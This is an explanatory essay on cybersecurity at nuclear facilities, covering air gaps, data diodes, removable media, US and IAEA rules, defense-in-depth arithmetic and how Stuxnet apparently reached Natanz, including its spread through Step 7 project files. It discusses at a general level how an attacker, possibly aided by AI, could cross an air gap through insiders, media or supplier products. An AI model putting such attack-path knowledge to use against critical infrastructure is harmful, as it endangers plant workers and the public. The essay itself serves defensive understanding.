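# Air gaps and physical access as barriers to cyberattacks on nuclear facilities: Stuxnet and the question of AI

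## How nuclear control systems are isolated, and what an attacker needs

Nuclear facilities, like most heavy industry, run their physical processes with computers, which read temperatures and pressures, open valves, drive motors and raise alarms. Operators protect the most important of these computers by keeping them off outside networks, which engineers call an air gap, and by restricting physical access to them. This raises the question of what an attacker who has only software can do to a plant whose controls touch no outside network.

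People were asking whether a cyberattack on an air-gapped nuclear facility requires physical access well before modern AI. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, made the question famous. The question is starker for AI systems, which can be very good at writing software but can't physically carry a USB drive into a plant. Answering it takes some knowledge of how a plant's computers are connected, and more knowledge of what routinely crosses the air gap.

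### From the office to the pump

A nuclear site has email, payroll and purchasing like any company, and these run on office IT with an internet connection. Deeper in sits the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Nuclear engineers usually say "instrumentation and control" for much the same thing. From the outside in, a simple plant looks like this:

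internet → office IT → boundary → control room and engineering workstation → controllers → sensors and equipment

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, divides the loop into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In a cooling-water loop, the sensor measures the water's temperature and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, works out a correction and sends a command to the actuator, such as the valve or motor that changes the flow. The cycle then repeats with a new reading, every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

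The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves and motors. PLCs have modest computing power. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025), a study on a working research reactor, describes an industrial PLC as having up to 512 megabytes of memory and a single 1 GHz processor.

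Engineers write the PLC's program on an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer on the same local network, and load it from there. Operators watch the process on control-room screens. An attacker who controls the workstation can therefore change how the pump runs, and one who can also falsify the readings can damage equipment while the screens look normal.

The safety system is separate from this line, with its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. It is meant to shut a process down or cool it when readings pass a limit. At Purdue University's research reactor, PUR-1, pressing the trip button cuts power to the magnets on the control rods, and the rods go fully into the core in less than a second, according to Dahm and colleagues.

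Designers used to separate safety systems from the ordinary controls by an air gap. Stouffer and colleagues note that some modern products exchange data with the controls or combine both jobs in one device. If the two share a network, one attack may compromise both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes guidance for nuclear sites, warned in a 2020 report on power plants that one attack might affect several channels of a reactor's protection system, or both the protection system and the ordinary controls. This could put the plant in a condition that its safety analysis never covered.

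### What counts as an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a protected system and outside networks. A common technical definition rules out only a physical connection and any automated transfer of data. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes an email discussion among people who write security rules for web certificates, in which one participant proposed adding "or wirelessly". Including wireless connections matters in a plant because an attacker who is near the equipment but cannot touch it could get in through a radio link.

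People also use the term for two weaker arrangements. One is a firewall, which filters a live connection. It passes the traffic its rules permit and drops the rest, so its strength depends on the quality of those rules. Even if the rules let only the protected side open a connection, data can flow both ways once it is open. An attacker can try to use that permitted traffic, so the IAEA wants further measures behind the firewall to catch such an attack.

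The other is a data diode, a device that lets data flow out of a protected network and physically prevents any flow back in. Plants use diodes so that managers can see production figures and engineers can monitor equipment wear from their desks. Because the hardware blocks inward traffic, there is no rule to get wrong, and a remote attacker cannot send a command through it. But unlike a true air gap, a diode still passes plant data to the office side, where an intruder can read them.

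Sellers of security products blur these distinctions. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* describes an "operational" air gap that keeps some connectivity through firewalls, and an "electronic" one that is a data diode. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside the physical kind, though it notes that they are less secure. These marketing pages are not reliable engineering sources, but they are fair evidence of how people use the term. A manager who calls a plant air-gapped may mean that it has physical separation, a data diode or a firewall, and a headline about hackers who "jumped the air gap" may describe only a badly configured firewall.

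### What still crosses the gap

Even under the strict definition of an air gap, people can carry data across it on removable media, which here means USB drives, discs, laptops and any other device that staff move by hand between systems.

A plant cannot do without this traffic. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that office computers last three to five years, while OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Often only one vendor can support it. Its software needs corrections over that time. The vendor and the plant both have to test each update, the plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to install it, and somebody has to bring the file in. Instruments drift, so technicians bring in calibration data and test equipment. Parts wear out, and the replacements arrive with software installed at a factory the plant does not run.

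The IAEA's 2018 guide *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* lists temporary maintenance, manual software updates, vendor support and purchasing among the activities that may open a path for an attack. It also lists portable devices and supplied products among the things that may carry malicious code, and counts the staff of vendors, contractors and suppliers among potential insiders. For the purpose of judging an air gap, an insider is anyone with authorised access who helps an attack, knowingly or unknowingly. This includes an employee who commits sabotage and an honest technician who unknowingly brings in an infected laptop.

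Isolation has a cost of its own. A computer that never goes online does not update itself, and known flaws can stay open for years. Antivirus software falls behind too. Malware that somebody does carry in may find easier targets than it would on the open internet. The IAEA adds a warning about management. If a plant presumes that isolation is enough, it is likely to underinvest in noticing an attack and recovering from one, and then a single failure of the gap may compromise the system behind it. (The agency is revising the 2018 guide, which by the IAEA's own account has gaps and no longer matches its newer publications.)

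### Kinds of facility, kinds of harm

The worst possible outcome differs greatly between types of nuclear facility. A power reactor uses a chain reaction to make steam. Its fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, so it needs cooling long after shutdown. If cooling fails for long enough, fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape. A research reactor such as PUR-1, used for teaching and experiments, works on the same physics but is much smaller and holds far less heat and radioactive material.

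An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. It has no chain reaction to control. Its weak point is the centrifuges, which turn very fast and can break. Fuel and waste sites make fuel, store it after use or treat the waste. Some hold material worth stealing, and a cyberattack there might target the alarms, door controls or stock records that guard it.

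The harms fall roughly in order of severity:

- theft of data
- lost output, when a process slows or stops
- damaged equipment
- a release of radioactive material

The IAEA grades the last of these by who is harmed. The levels range from doses that call for urgent protection of people on the site, to doses or contamination that call for it off the site, to severe health effects among the public. Theft of nuclear material has a separate scale, based on the category of the material, and the agency says there is no international consensus on how to merge the two scales.

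The same guide ranks the ways a compromised control function can go wrong. An alteration that nobody notices is the worst, followed by misbehavior that operators can see, and then outright failure. This order seems right because plants have procedures for equipment that stops, and a visible fault at least gets someone's attention, but operators have no reason to react to a change they cannot see.

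Dahm and colleagues list seven publicly known computer incidents at nuclear facilities between 2003 and 2016, not all of them attacks. The consequences ranged from stolen data and an unavailable safety display to reactor shutdowns and, at one enrichment plant, destroyed centrifuges. The list includes no release of radioactive material. It can't be used to estimate the probability of a release, because seven cases are few and operators have reasons to keep others quiet. The facilities also differ, so the damage at the enrichment plant is poor evidence of whether a power reactor's protection system would withstand an attack.

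### The four attack requirements

To do physical harm at an isolated plant, an attacker needs four things:

1. **Knowledge of the plant.** Which controllers it has, what they drive, how the process behaves and what the operators would notice.
2. **A way in.** A network path, or a person or object that crosses the gap.
3. **A payload that works there.** The payload is the part of a piece of malware that does the intended harm, as opposed to the part that spreads it. It has to work alone or with a live link to its operator.
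4. **An effect that safety systems do not stop.**

Stealing data requires less than sabotage does. The attacker does not need a payload that moves equipment or a way to defeat safety systems, but does need a way to get the data out.

In theory, as Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* explains, malware that spreads over the internet cannot infect an air-gapped machine, and command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and its operator, cannot affect it. The loss of that communication probably deserves as much attention as the barrier to infection, which discussions of air gaps dwell on. On a connected network, an intruder can look around, try something, see the result and try again. To attack an air-gapped system, he has to settle every decision in advance, for equipment he cannot see, and he may never find out if he has guessed wrong about a controller's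 model or a valve's timing. An air gap therefore raises the amount of knowledge an attack requires, but it does not keep that knowledge secret.

Physical access controls, mainly fences, guards, badge readers and locked cabinets, limit who can carry something into a plant. Many PLCs also have a key switch, which Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to leave in the "Run" position except while an engineer is programming the controller. If the switch actually blocks reprogramming, malware on the workstation cannot load a new program until somebody turns the key.

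Air gaps and physical access controls do not protect information stored elsewhere. Drawings, copies of PLC programs and supplier contracts are kept on office networks and with vendors, where an attacker can reach them through an ordinary remote intrusion. The IAEA's 2018 guide treats data theft as a possible step in planning sabotage. The barriers also do not determine whether the safety system will stop an attack's effect, which depends on how independent that system is and whether its designers foresaw the fault the attack produces.

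Dahm and colleagues write that when control systems were still isolated and proprietary, compromising one took specific knowledge that was not public and physical access to the equipment. An AI system skilled with software might well shorten the work of understanding stolen documents and writing a payload, but it cannot get into the facility by itself. It would need a person, a supplier's product or somebody's mistake to bring it inside.

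The later evidence on Stuxnet, other incidents, air-gap experiments and AI systems is easiest to interpret by checking which of these four requirements it concerns, because most of it concerns only one or two. An experiment that leaks data from an isolated computer by sound usually starts with malware already on that computer, so it doesn't show how the malware could get there. A test in which an AI system takes over a simulated controller across a network gives the AI access to that network from the start.

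## The security rules and the engineering case for them

American law does not require a nuclear plant to have an air gap. The main cybersecurity rule for US power reactors is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 2009. Its text, the eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, doesn't mention air gaps, data diodes or USB drives. It sets the results each plant must achieve, and the plant proposes how to achieve them. US plants isolate their most important computers anyway, partly because of the guidance on meeting the rule and partly because of an engineering argument about independent barriers, which can be tested with simple arithmetic.

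### From the rule to the plant

Section 73.54 requires plants to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyberattacks, up to and including the design basis threat, the official profile of the attacker a plant must be able to resist. It covers computers used for safety, physical security and emergency preparedness, along with any support equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Plants must protect these systems from attacks that alter or expose data, block access, or disrupt the equipment itself. They must also evaluate every modification to a protected system before making it, and train both employees and contractors.

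The rule makes the cybersecurity program a component of the physical protection program. When a system is isolated from outside networks, much of its cybersecurity depends on physical barriers such as gates and locked cabinets. But the duty falls on the plant's operator. Section 73.54 does not directly bind a supplier that keeps copies of the plant's drawings on its own office network, because the supplier is not a licensee.

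The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule. The 2023 revision clarified the advice on defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that a single failure does not let an attack succeed, and added newer material from NIST and the IAEA. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found that 54 of the 55 operating US plants based their plans on a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy body, and one used the NRC's guide. Both the template and the guide list 147 technical, operational and management controls.

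The NRC's guide sorts a plant's computers into security levels. Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, a third-party summary of the guide's 2010 edition, lists five. The systems that matter most for safety and security go in the most protected level. In the guide's model layout, data may flow out of the two most protected levels but not back in, and a data diode can enforce this restriction.

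The IAEA recommends much the same arrangement, using the concepts of levels and zones. A level is a set of security requirements, which are stricter where compromise would be worse. A zone is a physical and logical area holding systems that need the same protection. Two backup pumps can therefore share a level but sit in different zones, so that malware on one pump's controller has no path to the other. The agency's guide to computer security techniques (NSS 17-T) applies levels and zones to whole facilities, and its 2018 guide to instrumentation and control (NSS 33-T) applies them to the equipment that runs the process. Operators are not bound by either guide unless a national regulator requires them to follow it.

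In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges operators against published security principles that describe outcomes and largely let operators choose the methods. It can also prosecute, as it did over cybersecurity failings at Sellafield. Rules about outcomes can cover a new reactor design without being rewritten, but outsiders can't tell from them what equipment a given plant has installed.

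In an audit of the NRC's inspection program, the NRC Office of the Inspector General states that US plants isolate the critical digital assets behind their safety and security functions from external networks, including the internet. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (2015), from the British policy institute Chatham House, called it a myth that all nuclear facilities are air-gapped and reported that some had virtual private network connections, which carry private traffic over the internet. These statements can both be true, because Chatham House was describing facilities in general a decade earlier, while the Inspector General was describing selected computers at US power plants. A plant can have internet connections and still keep its reactor protection system off them. The audit does not prove that every gap is intact, since its purpose was to judge the inspection program and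 not to test the plants.

That inspection program is the main outside check on whether plants follow their plans. The NRC inspected each plant's cybersecurity every two years between 2022 and 2025, and has done so every three years from 2026. Two inspectors spend a week at the plant and work about 70 hours in total. The plant gets its first request for information 120 days before the visit. Eight weeks before, it gets questions about the systems the team has chosen to sample. The inspectors should be good at finding a misdrawn network or a missing record, but much less good at finding out how a tired technician uses a USB drive on an ordinary night.

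Even so, the two completed cycles turned up hundreds of "performance deficiencies". At 27 inspections a year, that is roughly two or more per visit. The auditors' summary doesn't break them down by severity, so it is unclear how many would have helped an attacker. The auditors judged the program robust and able to adapt to new threats, but found the guidance for evaluating controls unclear enough to produce inconsistent interpretations. The NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of them with less than a year's experience.

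### Media

The NRC's *Glossary of Security Terms* (2022) lists five pathways by which someone might reach a digital device: physical access, wired connections, wireless connections, the supply chain, and portable media and mobile devices. An air gap addresses only the wired and wireless connections, while the other three pathways involve a person or product that the plant has chosen to let in.

The usual control on media is a scanning station at the boundary, combined with drives that the plant owns and uses for nothing else. Urenco, a British-based company that enriches uranium at sites in several countries, is the best-described recent example. Power Magazine's *When Air Gaps Are Not Enough*, published in February 2026, sets out what the company did before and what it changed. (Its author is a sales manager at OPSWAT, the firm that sold Urenco the equipment.)

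Urenco divides its plants into zones, and files have to cross between them. Each site used to have its own procedure for scanning a drive, approving it, carrying it across and releasing the files. Staff carried drives across large sites, scanned them again at checkpoints and filled in forms at each one. Contractors' laptops had different configurations, and each needed separate checks. The article describes these controls as effective in preventing incidents, but they varied between sites and depended heavily on staff and paperwork.

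The company then installed the same inspection system everywhere. *Urenco Neutralizes Removable Media and Transient Device Threats for Their Nuclear Operations*, OPSWAT's own account by Abdou and Vereczki, describes how it works. Anyone who wants to bring in files puts the drive into a kiosk, which runs several antivirus engines over the contents, unpacks archives and checks where the software came from. The kiosk also takes suspect file types apart and rebuilds them without active content. The protected computers accept only approved encrypted drives holding files that have passed the scan and have not changed since. A separate device scans vendors' laptops before Urenco grants them access.

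The check at the protected computer is probably the most valuable part. A kiosk at the door works only if people use it, and a technician in a hurry might not. If the workstation rejects any drive that hasn't been scanned at the kiosk, a forgotten scan no longer defeats the control. Fast scanning also helps, because people find ways around slow controls. Dan Mosca, Urenco's head of OT security, spoke of staff spending "half an hour waiting for your USB drive to scan".

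Several antivirus engines will catch more known malware than one, but all of them may miss malware written for a single plant. A kiosk can strip down and rebuild a document because the safe parts are well understood. It can't do this with a PLC program or an update to a device's built-in software, which usually has to arrive exactly as the supplier made it. For those files, the plant depends mostly on the supplier's honesty and competence, and on its own testing.

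Neither account of the Urenco program reports how many infected drives the kiosks caught, how many they missed, or what happened when someone tried to get a test file past them. The program shows that an enrichment company can apply one media procedure across its sites and that its head of OT security likes the procedure. Neither account discusses the drawback that if every site relies on the same scanner, a flaw in that scanner exists at every site.

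Urenco now plans to add a managed file-transfer system, in which internal staff and outside partners upload files, software tests them, and a supervisor approves their release. This would reduce the use of USB drives. But if files enter a protected zone over a network cable, that zone no longer has an air gap in the strict sense, however good the checks are.

Data also enters power plants on portable media. OPSWAT's *PMMD (Portable Media and Mobile Device) Protection in the Nuclear Industry* still lists floppy disks among the media that carry data into air-gapped zones. But the legal duties differ by type of site. Section 73.54 applies to power plants, and in 2016 the NRC drafted a separate guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, to accompany a proposed rule for plants that make and process fuel.

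### People and suppliers

The security rules also cover the people who work at nuclear sites. US plants must give reasonable assurance that the people they let in are trustworthy, reliable and sober. Britain also vets nuclear workers, and has a two-person rule so that nobody does certain sensitive work alone. In *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom's Civil Nuclear Sector*, Benjamin and Hoff (2025) judge that vetting, the two-person rule and security training are together effective. They work for Dragos, an industrial security company, and wrote at ONR's request. They give no figures to support this judgement, though it may well be right about deliberate saboteurs.

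Personnel security is harder to extend to the honest technician. Vetting is meant to find reasons to distrust a person, and someone who doesn't know that his laptop carries malware will pass truthfully. A second person can see a colleague plug in a forbidden drive, but neither of them can see what is on a permitted one. An escort accompanying a contractor who lacks clearance can keep him out of the wrong room but can't tell whether his diagnostic program is clean.

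Benjamin and Hoff suggest additions that would partly address this. A plant can raise an alert when an account logs in outside its owner's shift, when a badge opens a door its owner does not normally use, or when somebody installs new software. It can also rotate jobs and divide duties so that nobody can do large-scale damage alone. Because these measures monitor behavior, they have some chance of catching a stolen password or an infected laptop as well as a malicious employee.

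Suppliers can reach a plant's systems without entering the site, because the plant orders their software and spare parts. Benjamin and Hoff recommend that operators ask for a bill of materials, a list of every hardware and software component in a product, and audit the companies that make it. They acknowledge that only large organizations can check hardware and built-in software, and even those can't check every part. An X-ray may show a chip added to a circuit board, but a chip swapped for a lookalike is nearly impossible to find. They also say that past stories about secret hardware implants were mostly exaggerated or untrue. The more ordinary danger is a tampered update, which a plant may install while following its own procedures correctly.

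### Why a captured controller is not a captured reactor

If all these controls fail and an attacker takes over the PLC that runs a reactor's cooling pump, the attacker can stop the pump and perhaps falsify the temperature on the operators' screens. This would be a serious breach, but it would not yet give the attacker control of the reactor, because the safety system has its own sensors and its own means of acting.

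In the simplest, hardwired form of that system, the temperature sensor drives an electrical switch. When the reading passes a limit, the switch cuts the current to the control-rod magnets and the rods drop, as they do when someone presses the trip button at PUR-1. This chain has no program for malware to rewrite and no network port. Cutting the power also makes the magnets release the rods, so it does not help an attacker. Engineers say such a system fails safe, meaning that loss of power or signal moves the equipment to its safe position.

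The NRC builds this into its definition of harm. A footnote in the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) explains that if an attack on a support system merely causes a safety system to act as designed, without radiological sabotage, this does not count as an "adverse impact". An attack that shuts a reactor down, and does nothing else, would fit that description. The electricity company and its customers might object, but the aim of the rule is to prevent a radiological release. (Since a Commission decision of 2010 the rule does reach into the balance of plant, the part of the site that turns steam into electricity, wherever equipment there bears on radiological safety.)

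A hardwired trip is excellent evidence that an attacker can't make the chain reaction run away, but weaker evidence that an attacker can't damage the fuel by interfering with cooling. Stopping the chain reaction takes one action, and gravity can do it. Removing the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown takes hours or days, and many reactors need pumps, valves and electricity for all that time, so switching the pumps off isn't safe. Reactors that cool themselves by natural circulation depend less on equipment an attacker could switch off.

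Many safety systems now run on software, and the NRC has a separate guide, Regulatory Guide 1.152, for the computers in them. These systems can't rely on the absence of software for their independence, so it has to come from something else. Engineers distinguish between redundancy and diversity. Four identical safety channels are redundant, and they protect well against one broken sensor. But if all four run the same code, they share any flaw in it, which is the concern behind the IAEA's warning that one attack might affect several protection channels together. Diverse channels use different equipment or different software, so that an attacker needs a different method for each.

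Maintenance can also undo independence that designers built in. A control system and a safety system may have separate sensors, cables and processors, but one engineer may still update both from the same laptop in the same week.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The engineering case and its main weakness both depend on multiplication. The numbers in this example are invented and are meant only to illustrate the reasoning.

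Suppose malware has to pass four barriers to do physical harm: the scan at the boundary, the checks on the person carrying it in, the restrictions on the engineering workstation, and the separate safety system. Suppose each barrier fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in one attempt is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Defense in depth is attractive because it can stop most attacks even when no single barrier is good. Each barrier in this plant lets through a tenth of the attempts that reach it, but together they stop all but one in ten thousand.

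The multiplication is valid only if passing one barrier doesn't change the chance of passing the next. In general, each number after the first has to be the chance of passing that barrier *given that the attacker has already passed the earlier ones*. Suppose a trusted contractor brings an infected laptop that the scanner does not recognize as infected. The escort knows the contractor, and the workstation is set up to accept that laptop, so whatever gets past the scanner also gets past the other two barriers. These three barriers fail together 1 time in 10, and only the safety system remains. The chance of passing all four is then 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher than if the barriers were independent.

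An attacker can also improve at one step. If malware gets better at evading the scanner, so that the scanner fails 1 time in 2, the chance of success in the independent case becomes 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 5 in 10,000, which is five times higher than before but still small. Repeated attempts raise the risk more. The chance of at least one success in 100 separate attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

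| Invented case | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent barriers, each failing 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| The same, with one barrier failing 1 time in 2 | 5 in 10,000 | about 5% |
| One laptop passes three barriers together | 1 in 100 | about 63% |
| One laptop, with those three failing together 1 time in 2 | 5 in 100 | more than 99% |

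The shared route can account for most of the risk even if it is rare. Suppose only 1 attempt in 20 involves such a laptop, and the other 19 face four independent barriers. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is then about 6 in 10,000, and the laptop accounts for more than four-fifths of it. On these numbers, a plant that wants to reduce its risk should look for the laptop before it buys a better scanner.

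Real attempts would not be independent. A hundred copies of the same file are closer to one attempt than to a hundred, since a scanner that catches the first will catch the rest. Defenders may also notice a failed attempt and close the route. Each attempt on an isolated plant also needs its own way across the air gap, so an attacker who can write malware a hundred times faster does not automatically get a hundred times as many attempts.

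Nobody can yet replace the invented numbers with measured ones. In a University of Idaho thesis on nuclear cybersecurity, Benjamin argues that compliance-based rules have left power plants unable to measure how well they could defend themselves. A plant can count how many of the 147 controls it has in place, but that count does not give the probability that any one of them will fail, much less that several will fail together. "High assurance" in section 73.54 is therefore a legal standard rather than a probability.

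### Reactors with fewer people and more connections

Most of this thinking was developed for large plants with hundreds of staff on site. Some developers of small reactors want to monitor many reactors from one center, run some of them remotely, replace cables with wireless sensors, and keep very few people on site. The operator of a microreactor at a mine or in a remote town may not be able to afford the crew of a large plant.

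Remote monitoring only requires data to flow out of the plant, so it can work through a data diode. Remote operation requires commands to flow in, which such a diode would block, so the plant has to rely on firewalls, encryption and a reliable way to verify the operator's identity. An attacker who steals the operator's access then has a live connection to the controls. A local, hardwired safety system could still shut the reactor down, but the plant would depend on it more than an isolated plant does.

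Wireless sensors give attackers a more limited way in, since an attacker using a radio would normally have to be near the site. Small crews mean fewer insiders to vet or for an attacker to fool, but a site may not have the two people that a two-person rule requires. If the nearest engineer is hours away, an attack also has more time to develop before anyone can inspect the equipment.

US rules have begun to accommodate such reactors. On March 30, 2026, the NRC published the final Part 53, a licensing framework for many kinds of reactor. A plant licensed under it may follow section 73.54 or a new alternative, section 73.110. The alternative, listed in the eCFR as *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires "reasonable assurance" where the older rule requires "high assurance". It also scales the whole cybersecurity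 program to the harm an attack could do.

Section 73.110 addresses two consequences of a cyberattack. An attack might disable digital functions that prevent a radioactive release large enough to exceed set dose limits beyond the site, or digital functions that physical security depends on, such as the systems that control alarms and doors. The operator analyzes which computers could lead to either result and protects those. The NRC's March 2026 guide to the new section has operators work through three tiers, starting with scenarios for the whole facility, then the systems involved, and finally the technical steps an attacker would need.

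Including the door controls makes sense because computers often operate modern locks. Fences and locks back up the air gap, but if an attack on a lock's computer can let an intruder into the controller room, the physical barrier depends on the digital one.

The new section neither bans nor approves remote operation or wireless links. An operator who wants them still has to show that an attack through them could not cause the listed consequences. Few of a very small reactor's computers might fall under the first heading if its worst accident would stay under the dose limits. That is sensible only if the dose analysis is right. The Part 53 rules also require a manufacturer that loads fuel into a reactor before shipping it to protect, at the factory, the digital systems for security, radiation monitoring and criticality.

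This approach is a change for the NRC. In 2014 the industry petitioned the agency to limit section 73.54 to digital assets closely linked to core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The agency denied the petition in 2021, in its *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. Section 73.110 differs from what the petition asked for, but it also starts from the worst consequences and works back to the computers. Slides by Sandia (2026), a US national laboratory, classify the older rules as "asset-focused" cybersecurity and follow them with "function-focused" cybersecurity and "cybersecurity by design". The hope is that designers will remove some hazards before anyone has to guard a computer against them.

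Existing plants may get the same choice. In June 2026 the NRC published a draft guide, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), that would let plants licensed under the older Parts 50 and 52 use section 73.110. It accompanies the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed overhaul of the security rules that was open for public comment until July 27. The proposal follows a 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens, and the NRC estimates that it would save industry and government between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. It would also change the controls on workers, reducing random drug and alcohol testing for most plant employees and allowing plants to escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a fitness-for-duty program. A separate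 rule for microreactors, which would also amend the security requirements, was scheduled for March 2026, according to the Health Physics Society, HPS (2026).

Flexible rules may suit a reactor with little radioactive material and strong passive safety. They also rely more on the judgement of each operator and of the inspectors who review its analysis. The NRC is asking for that judgement while it cuts cybersecurity inspections from 27 a year to 19 and removes one contractor from each inspection team.

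Benjamin and Hoff argue that air gaps are getting harder to keep, even at plants that do not plan to run anything remotely. ONR published their paper with Dragos but states that it is not official guidance. Dragos sells the kind of monitoring that the paper recommends, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest. Nuclear plants used to run on control systems that differed from site to site. As those wear out, operators replace them with standard products that use common software and are designed to exchange data. Keeping the old design is expensive and prone to error, and the engineers who understand it are retiring. Many modern security tools are also designed to use a cloud connection, so a plant that stays isolated may have to pay for two sets of defenses, a modern one for the office and an older one for the controls.

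Standard products also help an attacker with the first of the four requirements, knowledge of the plant. An attacker who has studied a common controller once can use the lesson at many sites, where he would previously have had to learn each one afresh. Some connections may come in without a decision by anyone at the plant: Benjamin and Hoff mention maintenance links that a vendor has not disclosed, and radio modems inside components. They give no count of British plants that have lost an air gap in any of these ways, so the paper is better read as an informed forecast than as a survey. (It also makes predictions about AI, which belong with the other expert forecasts.)

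They advise watching isolated networks as closely as connected ones. Supplier audits and controls on removable media will help, they write, but will not entirely remove the risk of malware getting past an air gap or a one-way device. Isolation makes monitoring easier because computers deep inside a plant tend to send the same few messages in the same pattern every day, so a new message stands out with few false alarms. Even malware that needs no link to its operator has to send commands to the equipment it is meant to move.

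## How Stuxnet got into Natanz

No published evidence shows Stuxnet crossing from an outside computer to one inside Natanz, so every full account of the delivery includes some guesswork. Antivirus companies collected thousands of copies of the malware and worked out how it spread and which companies it infected first, but the forensic record does not show how it got from the first infected companies into the plant. Journalists interviewed intelligence staff, most of them unnamed, about a man who reportedly carried it in.

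The attackers also delivered Stuxnet more than once. Researchers have recovered four versions, dating from 2007 to 2010, and the earliest spread so differently from the rest that it may have had a different carrier.

### The version that needed a carrier

The oldest known version is Stuxnet 0.5. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues (2013), in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study for the antivirus company Symantec, found two outside records of its age. The attackers registered its control servers in November 2005, and somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. (The build dates inside the code are mostly around 2001 and look unreliable.)

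Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens program engineers use to write PLC programs and load them onto the controllers. If somebody plugged a USB drive into an infected computer, the malware infected any Step 7 projects on the drive. It reached a new computer when an engineer there opened one of those projects. Engineers could also pass on an infected project by email. This version exploited a weakness in the Siemens software but used no flaws in Windows.

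The malware therefore could not spread further from an office computer without Step 7. This made it slow, but it suited an air-gapped plant very well, because engineers have to carry project files across the gap. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a German specialist in control-system security, describes the two likely ways in. Either somebody installed the malware directly on a computer, most likely a portable one used for engineering, or somebody brought in a USB stick with an infected project on it. This follows fairly directly from the code, but the code doesn't show who that person was or whether they knew they were bringing in malware.

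The evidence that Natanz was the target is strongest for version 0.5. McDonald and colleagues found that it looked for equipment labels containing the module names A21 to A28, which match modules publicly described at Natanz, and for groups of 164 centrifuges, the group size used at the plant. In a 2014 study that excluded version 0.5, the antivirus company Kaspersky still wrote that nobody knew for certain which site the attackers were targeting.

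Stuxnet 0.5 could download new code from its control servers, which posed as an internet advertising agency, but the attackers could not use that connection to explore a network or send detailed orders. They expected the final target to have no internet connection, so they also made infected computers on the same network pass newer code to each other. Once somebody brought one updated copy into a closed network, perhaps on a USB stick, every infected computer there could receive the update.

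The air gap denied the attackers a live link, but they could still correct mistakes if they could get another file carried in. They would have worked with delays of days or months and often with no report back, which makes software hard to debug but is much better than having only one try.

### The man with the water pump

Accounts of who ran the operation come mostly from journalists and their sources. Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on Stuxnet, says on the podcast Darknet Diaries that the United States and Israel ran it. David Sanger of the New York Times reported on the operation in June 2012. Langner thinks Sanger found perhaps five to ten high-ranking officials willing to talk, and says the operation's alleged code name was Operation Olympic Games. Officials who boast about a secret success may well be telling the truth about who was responsible, but they have reasons to embellish the details.

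Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence agency AIVD, together with American and British services, had infiltrated the supply network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani trafficker whose centrifuge design Iran was using. According to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, they also reported that a mechanic had released the virus. He worked for a front company doing jobs at Natanz, and secretly for the AIVD. The journalists believed at the time that he was Iranian.

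After further investigation by Modderkolk, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different account in January 2024. It named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai for a company that serviced Iran's oil and gas industry. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the AIVD recruited him in 2005, and that he did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. According to NL Times, the newspaper investigated for two years and interviewed dozens of people, including 19 employees of the two Dutch intelligence services. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) dates the delivery to 2007 and adds that, by the newspaper's account, neither van Sabben nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation or what the malware was.

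Nineteen intelligence employees is a lot of sources for a story like this, and I would take the claim that the Dutch had a man at Natanz more seriously than the details of what he carried. The security writer Cluley points out in *Stuxnet* that the identity of the mole changed between the two reports. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in January 2009, so he can't answer questions. According to SC Media's *investigation on stuxnet malware triggers doubt*, Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time of the operation, did not confirm the story about the pump.

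 The pump itself is the hardest part to believe. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet".

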